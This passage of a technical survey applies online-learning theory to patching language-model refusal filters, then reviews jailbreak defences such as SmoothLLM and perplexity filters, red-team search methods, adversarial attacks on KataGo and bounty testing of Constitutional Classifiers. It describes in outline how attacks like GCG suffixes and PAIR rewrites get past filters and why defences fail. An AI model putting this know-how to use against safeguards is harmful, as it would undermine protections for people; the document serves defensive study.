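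A developer would need the complete list of inputs, though not their labels, before the first release. This is possible for a backlog of stored messages but not for future ones. Haghtalab and colleagues (2022) relax the requirement by letting the adversary pick its inputs from a known set with K candidates per round. With K = 1,000 and a million rounds, the set has a billion candidates, and a majority vote over thresholds makes at most 29 mistakes. For arbitrary labels, the paper gives regret bounds of order √(dT ln K) for a slow learner and √(dTK) for an efficient one, up to logarithmic factors. For thresholds in the same example, these are about 2,600 and 32,000.

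The learner may instead have imperfect forecasts of the next inputs. Raman, Xie and Zhou (2025), in *Transductive and Learning-Augmented Online Regression*, study this for rules that output numbers and are scored by absolute error. If T^p of the T forecasts are wrong, the main part of their regret bound equals the total regret of T^p separate games, each with T^(1−p) known inputs. For functions whose total rise and fall is bounded, which include thresholds, regret on n known inputs grows like √n. A thousand wrong forecasts in a million rounds therefore give a bound of about 32,000, up to constants and logarithms, compared with about 1,000 for perfect forecasts.

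### Inputs that a simulator can imitate

A developer without a list of future inputs may still have a program that generates realistic ones. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assumes that nature draws the whole sequence of inputs from a single distribution over sequences. The inputs can depend on one another in any way, but nature fixes both the distribution and the labelling rule before play starts, so neither can depend on the learner's predictions. The learner can draw complete practice sequences from a simulator that approximates nature's distribution.

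If the simulator is exact, the data are realizable and the learner draws at least T practice sequences, it makes at most on the order of d log T mistakes in expectation. For thresholds and a million rounds, this bound is about 20 if the constant is 1.

With an inexact simulator, the bound also depends on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how poorly the simulator predicts nature's sequences. If nature always produces the same sequence, the divergence is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the simulator produces it. Suppose nature follows one binary search path and the simulator draws a path at random. Each path of T midpoints has probability 2^-(T−1), since the first midpoint is always 0.5, so the divergence is T − 1. The bound includes d times the divergence, so it guarantees almost nothing. Knowing that the inputs follow a binary search does not help the learner if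 it does not know which path the search will take.

Even a small divergence can require an enormous number of practice sequences. With N practice sequences and T rounds, the bound includes the divergence multiplied by T/log₂(1 + N/T). If the divergence is 1 and there are a thousand rounds, a million practice sequences reduce this term to about 100, but reducing it to 10 takes more than 10^33. Voitovych and colleagues prove that this trade-off is essentially unavoidable.

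With a simulator that can continue any given beginning of a sequence, an oracle-based learner can achieve regret of order √(dT(1 + divergence)), even if no rule fits the labels. If the simulator can't do this, some classes of VC dimension 1 are unlearnable with arbitrary labels, even if the simulator is exact.

For realizable data, Voitovych and colleagues also construct a universal simulator that covers every process a computer can sample within a given polynomial time limit. A learner that uses it needs no model of the particular process, and its error rate tends to zero at a speed that depends on the process's complexity. This guarantee covers attack scripts that ignore the filter's answers, however intricate, but not attackers who adapt to them.

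Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2026), in *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries*, consider an adversary that controls only the labels. The inputs are independent draws from a distribution the learner does not know. They report that Lazaric and Munos's 2009 method has regret of order √(dT log T), or about 3,700 for thresholds over a million rounds, but its running time grows with the number of rules. The first efficient method's regret grows like T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 over the same million rounds.

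Their own algorithm is efficient and restores the √T rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the adversary chooses its labelling rules from a simple enough class. Thresholds qualify, because two thresholds disagree on an interval and intervals have VC dimension 2. This setting resembles a filter that receives ordinary traffic but gets its labels from unreliable reviewers. However, the learner must see the adversary's whole labelling rule after each round, and a reviewer usually supplies only one label.

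### Counterexamples drawn at random

In the counterexample game described earlier, a hostile tester can report whichever failure reveals the least. *The Power of Random Counterexamples* (Angluin and Dohrn, 2017) removes that choice by drawing the counterexample at random from the proposed rule's errors, according to a known distribution.

If the learner may propose only rules from the class, a class of N rules can require on the order of N proposals in the worst case. When the counterexamples are random, Angluin and Dohrn's algorithm needs at most log₂ N proposals on average. Suppose a filter should block exactly one of 1,000 messages, and the developer releases the rule "block message 7". If the rule is wrong, it makes two errors, blocking message 7 and allowing the message it should block. A hostile tester always reports the wrongly blocked message, which eliminates only one rule, so the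 developer may need 999 reports. A tester who picks one of the two errors at random reveals the answer half the time, so the developer needs about two reports on average. A developer who could release "allow everything" would need only one report from either tester.

Later work simplified the learner and changed the analysis. When the target is drawn at random from a known distribution, *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (2018) has the learner propose a random rule from those that still fit. *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019) measures the value of a counterexample by how much it lowers the Littlestone dimension. It assumes a finite set of inputs, and its measure cannot be used for thresholds on the continuum because their Littlestone dimension is infinite.

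Random counterexamples do not end the process for those thresholds. Suppose the correct cut-off is 0.6, the filter uses 0.5, and the distribution is uniform. Every error lies between the two numbers, so a random report lands at 0.55 on average. If the developer moves the cut-off just past each reported score, each report halves the remaining error on average. After 20 reports, the average error is about one in ten million. But with probability one, no report lands exactly on 0.6, so some error always remains, and a tester who draws only from the errors can always report another.

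For thresholds, the tester's choice of counterexample matters little. A developer who always releases the midpoint at least halves the disagreement region after any counterexample, even one chosen by a hostile tester. On a million points, this takes at most 20 proposals, and Angluin and Dohrn's bound on the average number with random counterexamples is also about 20. Randomness mainly helps with classes such as the single blocked message, where a hostile tester can choose counterexamples that reveal almost nothing.

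To meet the assumption, a developer could draw inputs from the known distribution until one fails, then patch that failure. Each report takes more draws as the filter improves, about ten million when the error rate is one in ten million. Only reports count in the game, so the total can be infinite even when failures are extremely hard to find by chance. A tester who instead reports the easiest failure to find, or the most striking one, does not meet the assumption.

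### Permission to abstain

Other work lets the adversary choose difficult inputs but changes the learner's task. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty start with genuine inputs drawn independently from one distribution. The adversary may inject any number of others, all correctly labelled, without telling the learner which they are. The learner may abstain, so the adversary cannot force it to predict. The learner's error is the number of wrong predictions plus the number of abstentions on genuine inputs, so abstaining on an injected input does not add to the error.

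For thresholds, the learner can avoid all wrong predictions by abstaining whenever the input falls inside the disagreement region. Injected inputs have correct labels, so they can only shrink this region. The earlier argument for independent draws therefore still applies, and the nth genuine input falls inside the region with probability at most 2/n. Over a million rounds, the learner wrongly abstains fewer than 28 times on average. It does not need to know the distribution.

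This strategy fails for some other classes of VC dimension 1. Suppose each rule answers yes at a single point of the interval and no everywhere else. Until the learner sees a yes, every new input lies in the disagreement region, so under this strategy it would abstain on all of them. It should instead predict no, because a mistake would reveal the target. The general algorithm abstains on uncertain inputs unless a wrong prediction would teach it enough. If it knows the distribution of genuine inputs, it can estimate how much a label would teach it, and its total error is at most of order d² log T.

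Not knowing the distribution can again hurt the learner. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) proves that for some class of VC dimension 1 and any α between 0 and 1, an adversary can force either T^α/32 wrong predictions or T^(1−α)/2 wrong abstentions. With α = 1/2 and a million rounds, that is about 31 wrong predictions or 500 wrong abstentions. For VC dimension 1, known algorithms match this trade-off up to constant and logarithmic factors.

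For every class of finite VC dimension d, Yu and Blanchard give an algorithm that, over T rounds against an oblivious adversary, makes at most order T^(3α) wrong predictions and d² ln^(5/3)(T) T^(1−α) wrong abstentions, for any α up to 1/3. When α = 1/4, both bounds grow like T^(3/4), apart from the logarithmic factor. At that α, even with d = 1 and the constant set to 1, the bound on abstentions falls below the number of rounds only after several hundred million rounds. Linear classifiers have a similar guarantee against adaptive adversaries, but it is not known whether every class of finite VC dimension does.

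A developer would need steady genuine traffic, correct labels and somewhere to send the inputs on which the filter abstains. In the basic version, the learner sees the true label even after abstaining, so someone has to review those cases. Yu and Blanchard also give an algorithm for when these labels stay hidden, with nearly the same guarantees. In either case, the error count can leave out much of the burden of abstentions. If an attacker injects half a million messages into the disagreement region, the filter may send them all to human reviewers without adding an error.

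### Rules that survive small changes

Montasser and colleagues leave the adversary unrestricted and weaken the benchmark the learner is compared with. When calculating regret, they count an error against a benchmark rule if it would mislabel any input within distance γ of the one presented. If some rule makes no errors even on this count, the data have a margin.

The learner can then treat the inputs as nearly known in advance. It chooses a finite set of points such that every possible input lies within γ of one of them, and replaces each input by the nearest point. A rule that is correct throughout the neighbourhood of an input is also correct at the replacement. The learner therefore only has to consider the ways the class can label the chosen points. If there are m points, its regret against the relaxed standard is at most

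√(Td ln(em/d)).

For thresholds with γ = 10^-6, half a million points are enough, and the bound for a million rounds is about 3,800. In n dimensions, ln m can grow in proportion to n. For linear classifiers with a hundred coordinates and γ = 0.1, the general bound is about 175,000, but Montasser and colleagues prove a better one for this class. For some classes, any bound must depend on the number of points.

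They also study a gentler standard that adds random Gaussian noise to each input and counts an error unless the rule correctly labels clearly more than half of the noisy versions. The bound again depends only logarithmically on the size of the noise.

A learner can meet these bounds and still make many mistakes against the binary search. The inputs of a random binary search close in on a cut-off, and all those after about the first 20 lie within a millionth of it. Under the relaxed standard, a threshold within γ of that cut-off is counted as wrong in nearly every round, and a threshold further away in about half of the rounds. Even the best threshold is therefore counted as wrong about half of the time. A learner that is wrong equally often has almost no regret, although it makes 500,000 mistakes in a million rounds. The guarantee is useful to a developer only if most inputs lie away from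 the boundary or if errors close to it do little harm. The developer also needs a measure of distance under which small changes to an input should not affect the correct answer.

The table compares the main versions of these assumptions for a class of VC dimension d. The threshold figures are for a million rounds, and an asterisk marks those calculated with unknown constants set to 1.

| Assumption | General bound | Thresholds | What the developer must know or control |
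|---|---|---|---|
| Margin γ | 1/γ² mistakes for the perceptron | 19 mistakes for γ = 10^-6, midpoint learner | That no input comes within γ of the boundary |
| Inputs announced in advance | d log₂(en/d) mistakes on n inputs | 19 mistakes | The complete list of inputs |
| Exact simulator, realizable data | order d log T mistakes | 20 mistakes* | How to generate realistic sequences; inputs must not react to the filter |
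| Random inputs, adversarial labels | regret of order √(dT log T) | regret of 3,700* | That inputs are independent draws from one distribution |
| Random counterexamples | log₂ N proposals on average for N rules | no limit on the continuum | A finite list of rules, the distribution, and how testers select failures |
| Free abstention on injected inputs | total error of order d² log T if the distribution is known | no wrong predictions, fewer than 28 wrong abstentions on average | Steady genuine traffic, correct labels, and a fallback for abstentions |
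| Comparison with rules that survive changes of size γ | regret of √(Td ln(em/d)) with m covering points | regret of 3,800 for γ = 10^-6 | A distance under which small changes should not alter the answer |

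## What the guarantee would require of a patched language model

Suppose a language model's only decision about each prompt is whether to answer or refuse, and the developer patches it after every wrong decision. The developer needs five premises to conclude from the theory of smoothed adversaries that errors will become rare.

1. Each prompt is a draw from a σ-smooth distribution, and σ is large enough to give a useful bound.
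2. The developer knows the reference distribution.
3. Some rule in a class of finite VC dimension decides every prompt correctly.
4. The developer sees every error and learns the correct decision.
5. Each patch changes the model's rule in the way the proof requires.

If all five conditions hold and the correct rule stays fixed, the cover bound applies, and on average the model makes at most d log₂(41T²/σ) + 1 errors over T prompts.

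If no rule in the class is always right, the guarantee is only a regret bound, and the model may keep making about as many errors as the best rule in the class. If some errors stay hidden, the bound covers only those that are revealed. Block and Simchowitz prove that their bound for linear rules still holds when the adversary hides labels, but they don't count mistakes in the rounds with hidden labels. If each patch moves the rule only slightly past the reported failure, the total number of mistakes can reach about 1/σ, as it did for the careless learner of thresholds.

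The premises about σ and the reference distribution need more discussion, because it isn't obvious what either would be for text.

### The σ of a prompt

If an attacker sends the same prompt every time, the largest possible σ is that prompt's reference probability. For text, σ is so small that it is easier to give log₂(1/σ), in bits. A σ of one in a million is about 20 bits.

Varying the prompt helps only a little. If the attacker picks at random among K prompts that each have reference probability p, σ rises from p to Kp. A thousand rewordings of a 120-bit prompt therefore reduce log₂(1/σ) only from 120 to about 110 bits.

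The simplest reference distribution is uniform over strings of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token contributes log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, so a 30-token prompt comes to about 498 bits. The developer knows this distribution exactly, but almost all of its strings are gibberish.

Past traffic is a base distribution closer to what people send. If a prompt made up one in a million past messages, an attacker who always sends it is σ-smooth with σ = 10⁻⁶, and log₂(1/σ) is only about 20 bits. But a prompt that nobody has sent before has probability zero under past traffic, so an attacker who sends it is not σ-smooth for any σ > 0.

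A language model trained on past traffic avoids these zeros. The probability of a prompt is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) treats such a model as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform one, which gives every word some probability. For illustration, if ordinary prompts average 4 bits per token, a 30-token prompt comes to 120 bits.

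The total can be far higher for strange prompts, since one token with a predicted probability of one in a billion adds 30 bits. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) mixes a small share of the uniform distribution into every prediction to keep a loss function finite, and this would also limit the total. With a share of 1%, no token adds more than about 23.3 bits and no 30-token prompt exceeds 698, while the total for an ordinary prompt rises by less than half a bit.

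Mixing whole strings gives a better limit. Suppose the reference distribution draws the entire prompt from either the language model or the uniform distribution, with equal probability. Every prompt is then at least half as likely as it is under either distribution alone, so its figure is at most one bit above the smaller of its figures under the two, and never above 499 bits. This is an example of Block and Simchowitz's remark that changing the reference distribution adds only a logarithmic term to a bound that is itself logarithmic in 1/σ.

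### Which bounds survive

There are finitely many strings of up to 30 tokens, and the mixture gives each of them nonzero probability. Every attacker is therefore σ-smooth for some σ, even one who chooses each prompt exactly. So the practical questions are how small σ is and whether the developer knows the reference distribution.

Without the limit on length, an attacker could put all the probability on any one of infinitely many strings. That would violate generalized smoothness, which Blanchard and colleagues show is necessary if every class of finite VC dimension is to be learnable.

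The table applies the earlier bounds to a linear filter with 1,000 weights, whose VC dimension is at most 1,000. The last two rows ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

| | Uniform reference, 498 bits | Traffic model, 120 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors over a billion prompts, reference known (upper bound) | 563,000 | 185,000 |
| Possible errors with careless patching, about 1/σ | 10^150 | 10^36 |
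| Prompts before the general efficient learner's regret bound drops below one error per prompt | 10^78 | 10^21 |
| The same when the learner does not know the reference | 10^153 | 10^39 |

A bound that depends on log(1/σ) is still informative at these values, since the 185,000 errors amount to fewer than one in 5,000 prompts. If the bound depends on 1/σ, or even on its square root, it is uninformative for any number of prompts that a company will ever receive.

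Under the uniform reference, however, even the logarithmic bound is no better than one obtained by counting the possible prompts. The earlier counting argument for inputs known in advance, applied to all 10^150 possible prompts, gives a limit of about 490,000 errors. That limit holds against an unrestricted adversary, however many prompts it submits. The smoothness argument gives a higher limit of 563,000 errors over a billion prompts.

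The traffic model improves on counting if attackers' prompts are about as ordinary as the 4-bit figure assumes. The advantage also depends on prompt length. At 4 bits per token, a 1,000-token prompt comes to 4,000 bits, and the bound for a billion prompts rises to about 4.1 million errors.

### What the developer has to know

A developer may choose any reference distribution, even one that is not the true source of the prompts, and then knows it by construction. One option is a language model whose probabilities the developer can compute. A bad choice makes σ smaller, because prompts that attackers favour may have very low probability under the chosen distribution. One therefore cannot judge the first two premises separately.

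A developer who can compute the probability of a given prompt would also need to calculate the probability that two rules disagree. The cover argument allows a rule and its proxy to disagree with a reference probability of at most σ/T², which is less than 10^-54 at 120 bits and a billion prompts. To expect even one such disagreement, the developer would have to test the two rules on about 10^54 random prompts from the language model. The developer would instead need rules with enough structure to calculate the probability directly, as is possible for linear rules when the reference distribution is uniform on a ball. No comparable calculation is available for the rules inside a large language model.

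Without such knowledge, the developer is back in the case of an unknown reference distribution, where regret can grow with 1/√σ.

Giving the filter less information can also raise σ. Block and Simchowitz prove that a σ-smooth input stays σ-smooth after any fixed transformation, if we transform the reference distribution in the same way. A summary of the prompt therefore has at least as large a σ as the prompt, and possibly a much larger one. Suppose the filter sees only which of 1,000 topics a prompt belongs to, and all topics are equally likely under the reference distribution. Every attacker then has a σ of at least 1/1,000, so log₂(1/σ) is at most 10 bits.

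But a filter based on topics must treat all prompts on one topic alike. A student's question about pesticides and a request for help with a nerve agent may both fall under chemistry, and if they do, no topic-based rule decides both correctly. The developer gets a better σ but can no longer assume that some rule in the class is right.

### Noise added by the defender

A defender could perturb each prompt at random before the model reads it, rather than hope that attackers are imprecise. The method comes from image recognition. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) classify an image by adding Gaussian noise to it many times and taking the classifier's most frequent answer. They prove that sufficiently small changes to the image cannot alter this answer. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their classifier had a certified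 accuracy of 49% against all changes of total length below 0.5. A change of that length could move one colour value of one pixel by half its range.

This certificate covers small changes to a single input and a classifier that does not learn during the attack. For the learning game, Montasser and colleagues also consider a benchmark based on such noise, the best rule's average error on noisy versions of the inputs. The regret is then at most about

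√(Td ln(V/v)),

where V is the volume of the space of inputs and v is roughly the volume over which the noise spreads each one.

Wider noise makes v larger and the regret smaller, but it may also make the comparison with the best rule worthless. If the noise changes the correct answer in a third of cases, even the best rule errs in about a third of the rounds, and a learner with low regret can err about as often. The noise must therefore spread the inputs widely without changing the correct answer.

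Voting relaxes the second requirement somewhat. If a rule is wrong on 40% of the noisy copies in every round, the majority vote is still right every time. Montasser and colleagues note that the average error can grow in proportion to T while the error under a majority-vote standard stays at zero.

### Perturbing text

Gaussian noise does not apply directly to text, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) instead deletes random parts of the user's query and leaves the developer's instructions intact. Deleting half of a 30-token query would leave 15 tokens and reduce the uniform figure from 498 bits to 249. The model would also have to work out what the user wanted from half the words.

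SmoothLLM, a defence by Alexander Robey and colleagues, makes several copies of a prompt, replaces some characters at random in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) uses an example with 240 characters, of which the defence changes 10%. If each of the 24 changed characters becomes a different one from an alphabet of 100, there are about 2^268 equally likely results, out of about 2^1,595 strings of this length. Against the uniform reference, the noise therefore reduces the worst case only from 1,595 bits to 1,326. Changing half of the characters would still leave 563 bits, and few people could read the result.

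Character noise can stop some attacks without making σ large, because those attacks are fragile. One common method, GCG, searches for a nonsense string that makes a model comply when the string is appended to a harmful request, and changing a few characters often stops it from working. SmoothLLM's original guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of this string have changed.

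Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two open models with 7 billion parameters each. The attacks' success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed but did not reach zero. On Llama 2, the fitted curves level off at 1.3% for scattered changes and 4.3% for changes to a block of neighbouring characters. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore allow a small chance that a damaged attack still works. They calculate that if this chance is at most 5% after six changes, about ten copies are enough for the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time.

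This guarantee assumes an attacker who cannot adapt to the noisy copies. It is also weaker than a mistake bound, because a 5% failure rate allows 50,000 successful attacks in a million attempts, and nothing in the method lowers that rate as the game goes on.

The noise also damages ordinary prompts. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models followed the instructions in 541 harmless test prompts. They compared SmoothLLM with their own method, which disturbs characters or words and then repairs the prompt, for example by correcting its spelling, translating it or paraphrasing it. The attack figures come from PAIR, adapted to each defence. PAIR uses a second language model to write and revise fluent jailbreaks.

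| Model | Instructions followed, no defence | SmoothLLM | Noise and repair | Attack success, SmoothLLM | Attack success, noise and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 38.1% | 19.8% | 36.7% | 60% | 22% |
| Llama 2 | 36.6% | 17.0% | 33.6% | 8% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 61.6% | 31.3% | 58.0% | 28% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 40% | 16% |

On three of the four models, SmoothLLM cut the share of instructions followed by about half. In one example, a user asked for a letter entirely in lowercase, but after noise changed some of the words in the prompt, Vicuna used ordinary capitals. Repairing the prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the inventors ran these tests themselves, on models that are now old.

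The guarantee in the title also depends on an assumption. Lin and colleagues prove that ten noisy copies of an attack give a 95% chance of refusal if the model refuses each copy with a probability of about 89%. With more copies, the required probability falls towards 50%, but never below it. To show that enough noise will meet this requirement, they assume that the chance of refusal rises at least in proportion to the amount of noise, which would be false for an attack that survives rewording.

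Repair also makes smoothness harder to achieve. It makes the noise tolerable by restoring the user's request, which leaves randomness mostly in the wording. The correct decision depends on the request, so any noise that preserves the decision must also preserve most of the request. If a prompt comes to 120 bits under the traffic model and the defence spreads it over 2^40 equally likely rewordings, the defence randomises 40 bits and the attacker still controls the other 80 exactly.

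A defender can guarantee a minimum σ more directly by rejecting improbable prompts. If a filter blocks every prompt that averages more than 8 bits per token under a chosen language model, every admitted prompt of up to 30 tokens totals at most 240 bits. Any attacker limited to those prompts is smooth, with σ of at least 2^-240, relative to a reference distribution the developer has chosen. For the linear filter with 1,000 weights, the bound would be about 305,000 errors over a billion prompts.

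Lin and colleagues include a filter of this kind in their comparison. The filter reduced the success rate of GCG's nonsense strings on Vicuna from 95.2% to zero and hardly affected harmless prompts. The success rate of PAIR's fluent jailbreaks fell only from 98% to 96%.

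## Whether red teams behave like smoothed adversaries

A *red team* is a group that attacks a system with permission, so that the developer learns of failures before anyone exploits them. Red teams mainly write prompts by hand, use programs to sample variations of known prompts, or use programs to optimise inputs against the current model. The smoothness assumption fits a method only if the method cannot put much probability on inputs that ordinary sampling would almost never produce.

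### Three ways of searching

A person can type any prompt and send it repeatedly, so one determined tester, measured against a model of past traffic, may have a σ as small as the 2^-120 of the earlier example. But testers have to think of their prompts, and many have the same ideas. If we take the ideas of comparable testers as the reference distribution, a large crowd looks like a series of draws from it, with σ close to 1. Nobody can write that distribution down, so the developer would face the harder game with an unknown reference. The description also stops fitting once a skilled tester spends weeks on one promising weakness.

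A program that samples variations is smooth by construction. Independent draws have σ = 1 relative to the program's own generator. If the program draws N variations and submits only the most promising one, the submission can fall in a given set only if at least one draw does. The probability of that is at most N times the set's probability under the generator, so σ is at least 1/N. Even when the program chooses the best of a million variations, log₂(1/σ) is at most 20 bits.

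Optimisation is different because it selects repeatedly. Suppose a program draws 16 variations of an input, keeps the best, draws 16 variations of that one, and continues for 30 stages. Each stage can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 16, compared with varying the input at random. After 30 stages σ can be as small as 16^-30, which is again 2^-120, although the program has made only 480 draws. Selecting once from independent draws would require about 10^36 draws to concentrate as sharply.

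The program can be this precise only if its scores help it find failures. It can get such scores by querying the current model, or a simulation of it, as OpenAI's automated attacker does when it revises an injection.

### The discovery-time test

Suppose a developer patches every failure that a red team reports and records how much searching it takes to find the next one. Against a smoothed source, once the disagreement region is small, each patch by a learner like the midpoint learner at least halves the greatest possible chance of another failure. The expected wait for the next failure must then grow geometrically, and the patched rule should rarely fail on fresh draws from the same source. An unrestricted adversary knows where the surviving rules disagree, so it can keep finding failures without searching longer after each patch.

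The contrast is less sharp in practice because a real tester has to search for failures. Suppose a filter's cut-off differs slightly from the correct one, and the tester can recognise a wrong answer. The tester first tries the midpoint of the scale. If the filter correctly answers yes, both cut-offs lie at or below the midpoint, and if it correctly answers no, both lie above it. The tester then repeats this on the half containing both cut-offs, until a score falls between them and the filter gets it wrong. If the cut-offs are a billionth of the scale apart, this takes at most 30 tests, whereas uniform random draws take a billion on average. A patch that halves the gap doubles the average number of tests for the random tester but adds only one for the bisecting tester.

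A worst-case searcher also slows down, and with a fixed budget it eventually stops finding failures. A bisecting tester with 20 tests per release may find nothing once the gap is below one in a million, even though a few more tests would reveal an error. A developer could tell the two kinds of tester apart by checking whether the number of tests needed to find a failure rises by a constant factor or by a constant amount, but that takes a long series of patches. It is quicker to give the same tester a larger budget. With ten times as many tests, the random tester can reach gaps about ten times smaller, while the bisecting tester goes from gaps of 2^-20 to gaps of 2^-200.

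Longer waits between new failures are also weak evidence that patches generalise. Suppose a program has one failure that occurs on half of all random inputs, another on a quarter, another on an eighth and so on, and each patch repairs exactly one of them. The common failures tend to appear first, so each new one takes about twice as long to find as the last, even though no patch generalises.

### Random testing of software

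Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it many randomly generated or altered inputs until it crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. They found that each additional bug in the same amount of time required multiplying the number of machines by a roughly constant factor. On 25 programs with one known vulnerability each, a straight line relating the number of bugs found to the logarithm of the number of machines explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

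Using 512 machines cut the time to find the same 166 crashes again from almost six hours to under a minute.

Their explanation treats each bug as a type of input that the fuzzer generates with some fixed probability. If bug i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of bugs found after n inputs is the sum over all bugs of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

When a few bugs are common and many are extremely rare, each doubling of n reveals roughly the same number of new bugs. In one simulation, Böhme and Falk gave 1,000 bugs different chances of being found, spread evenly over 32 halvings, so each doubling reveals about 31 more bugs until the rarest have been found. This pattern doesn't hold if all bugs are equally likely to be found or only one remains.

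Fuzzing therefore shows the growing wait that the theory predicts for a smoothed source, but the wait grows because some bugs are rarer than others. Nobody patched the programs during the experiments, so the results cannot show whether fixing a bug would have prevented related failures.

Böhme and Falk also simulated the larger numbers of machines, by compressing the timestamps of real runs and assuming that machines share discoveries instantly. They quote practitioners who point out that a better fuzzer can reduce the resources needed to find a given bug by orders of magnitude. Even an unchanged fuzzer can speed up. On a library for reading XML files, progress followed one straight line until the amount of code reached suddenly increased, and then followed a second line. Both fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code and vary them further, so a single lucky input can lead to code that earlier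 sampling almost never reached.

### Repeated patching in Go

The board game Go offers a detailed record of an optimising attacker and a defender who patches, although the programs date from 2022 to 2024. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. Earlier researchers had trained an attacking program that won 97% of its games against KataGo, even though it loses to human amateurs. The attacker wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones whose danger KataGo misjudges.

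KataGo still had this flaw after training on about 2.9 billion samples, mostly from games against itself. The attacker found it by playing against a frozen copy of the network and learning from the results. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that one of its authors, a Go expert, then learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without computer help. Optimisation can therefore find positions that ordinary play rarely reaches, and people can then steer games directly to them.

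Tseng and colleagues patched KataGo in nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo's win rate levelled off, then trained the attacker against the patched network. With a moderate amount of search per move, each patched network quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the previous attacker. But the last attacker still won 59% of its games against the last network when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, and 42% when it searched 65,536.

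Training the nine successive attackers took 238, 439, 273, 1,195, 862, 304, 491, 308 and 1,005 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor working for a day). If the compute had doubled every round, the ninth attacker would have needed about 61,000 GPU-days. The compute fell in four of the eight steps between rounds, though growth of 20% a round would fit the first and last figures.

Tseng and colleagues did not train every attacker to the same standard, so these figures are an imperfect test. They stopped several middle rounds while the attackers could still beat only versions of KataGo that searched very little, so the small amounts of training in those rounds may hide a real increase in difficulty. They think it more likely that those attackers got stuck in poor strategies, since the ninth attacker also beat all the earlier networks.

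Meanwhile, KataGo's developer was patching the official program by adding positions from known attacks to its training. The table shows how much extra training a new attacker needed against each successive version. Each attacker after the first started from an existing one.

| KataGo version | Extra training for the attacker (GPU-days) | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 search steps |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the patches | 2,223, from scratch | 97% |
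| May 2023, after 5 months of patching | 1,155 | 47% |
| December 2023, after a year | 1,098 | 65% |
| May 2024, after 1.4 years | 293 | 75% |

The cost did not rise with patching, which is what one would expect from an unrestricted adversary. But the win rates differ, and Tseng and colleagues suspect the December 2023 attacker was expensive mainly because of its slow training schedule.

The developer's patches also show the difference between a fixed source and a renewed search. After he added positions from the December 2023 attacker, that attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, but the new attacker in the last row then found another version of the ring.

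The attackers in Go trained against a network that stayed the same throughout the search, whereas the learner in the theory may change its rule after every mistake. Tseng and colleagues suggest studying defences that update while the attacker is still learning. But a company that releases a fixed model and patches it weeks later is closer to the Go network than to the theoretical learner.

### Patches within and beyond an attack family

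Peng and colleagues retrained a jailbreak filter on one example of each of six strategies, plus imitations of those examples. The filter then blocked most new attacks, even altered ones. Similar and altered attacks together succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with about 12% when the filter was retrained on the original examples alone, so the imitations accounted for much of its success.

A patch's effect also depends on how it represents the reported case. In another defence, a language model wrote text patterns to block the observed attacks. With only one example per strategy, these patterns cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 15, but they lost much more of their effect on altered versions than the retrained filter did.

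All the altered versions belonged to the same six strategies, so the experiment tests how well a patch generalises within a family and slightly beyond it, but not to an entirely new family. The attacks also came from prepared test sets rather than a new search against each patched filter. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to design attacks that exploit it. They consider rapid patching most suitable when a single failure does little harm and the developer can detect successful attacks quickly.

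The Go experiments did include a different family of attack. After a year of official patches against the ring attack, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker from an early starting point to encourage it to explore. It found a new exploit in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and it won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps per move. The developer then added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, after which the attack won none of 200 games. The earlier patches had not protected KataGo from the new family, or even from every kind of ring attack.

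A theorist also has to define what counts as a family. A patch that resolves one family removes a fixed share of the remaining errors only if there are few families, or if most of the probability lies in the first ones testers find. Testing six strategies chosen in advance cannot show whether either condition holds.

### Tests of language-model safeguards

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) provides more recent evidence from Anthropic's filters of that name, which screen a model's conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered rewards through HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform, to anyone who could find a *universal jailbreak*, meaning a single strategy that defeats the safeguards on most questions in a domain. Testers had ten target questions and spent an estimated 4,720 hours, based on usage logs and a survey, with a 90% confidence interval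 of 3,242 to 7,417. The top of that range is more than twice the bottom, so measurement error alone could hide one of the doublings that the discovery-time test looks for.

Further testing revealed two classes of attack that could get past that system, which had looked robust at first. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the older design, which checked prompts and answers separately, with a filter that reads each answer together with its prompt. It then introduced a two-stage version that uses less compute, in which a small filter examines every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a larger filter.

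The testers' task was to get answers to eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five. It succeeded on a question if the answer met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer.

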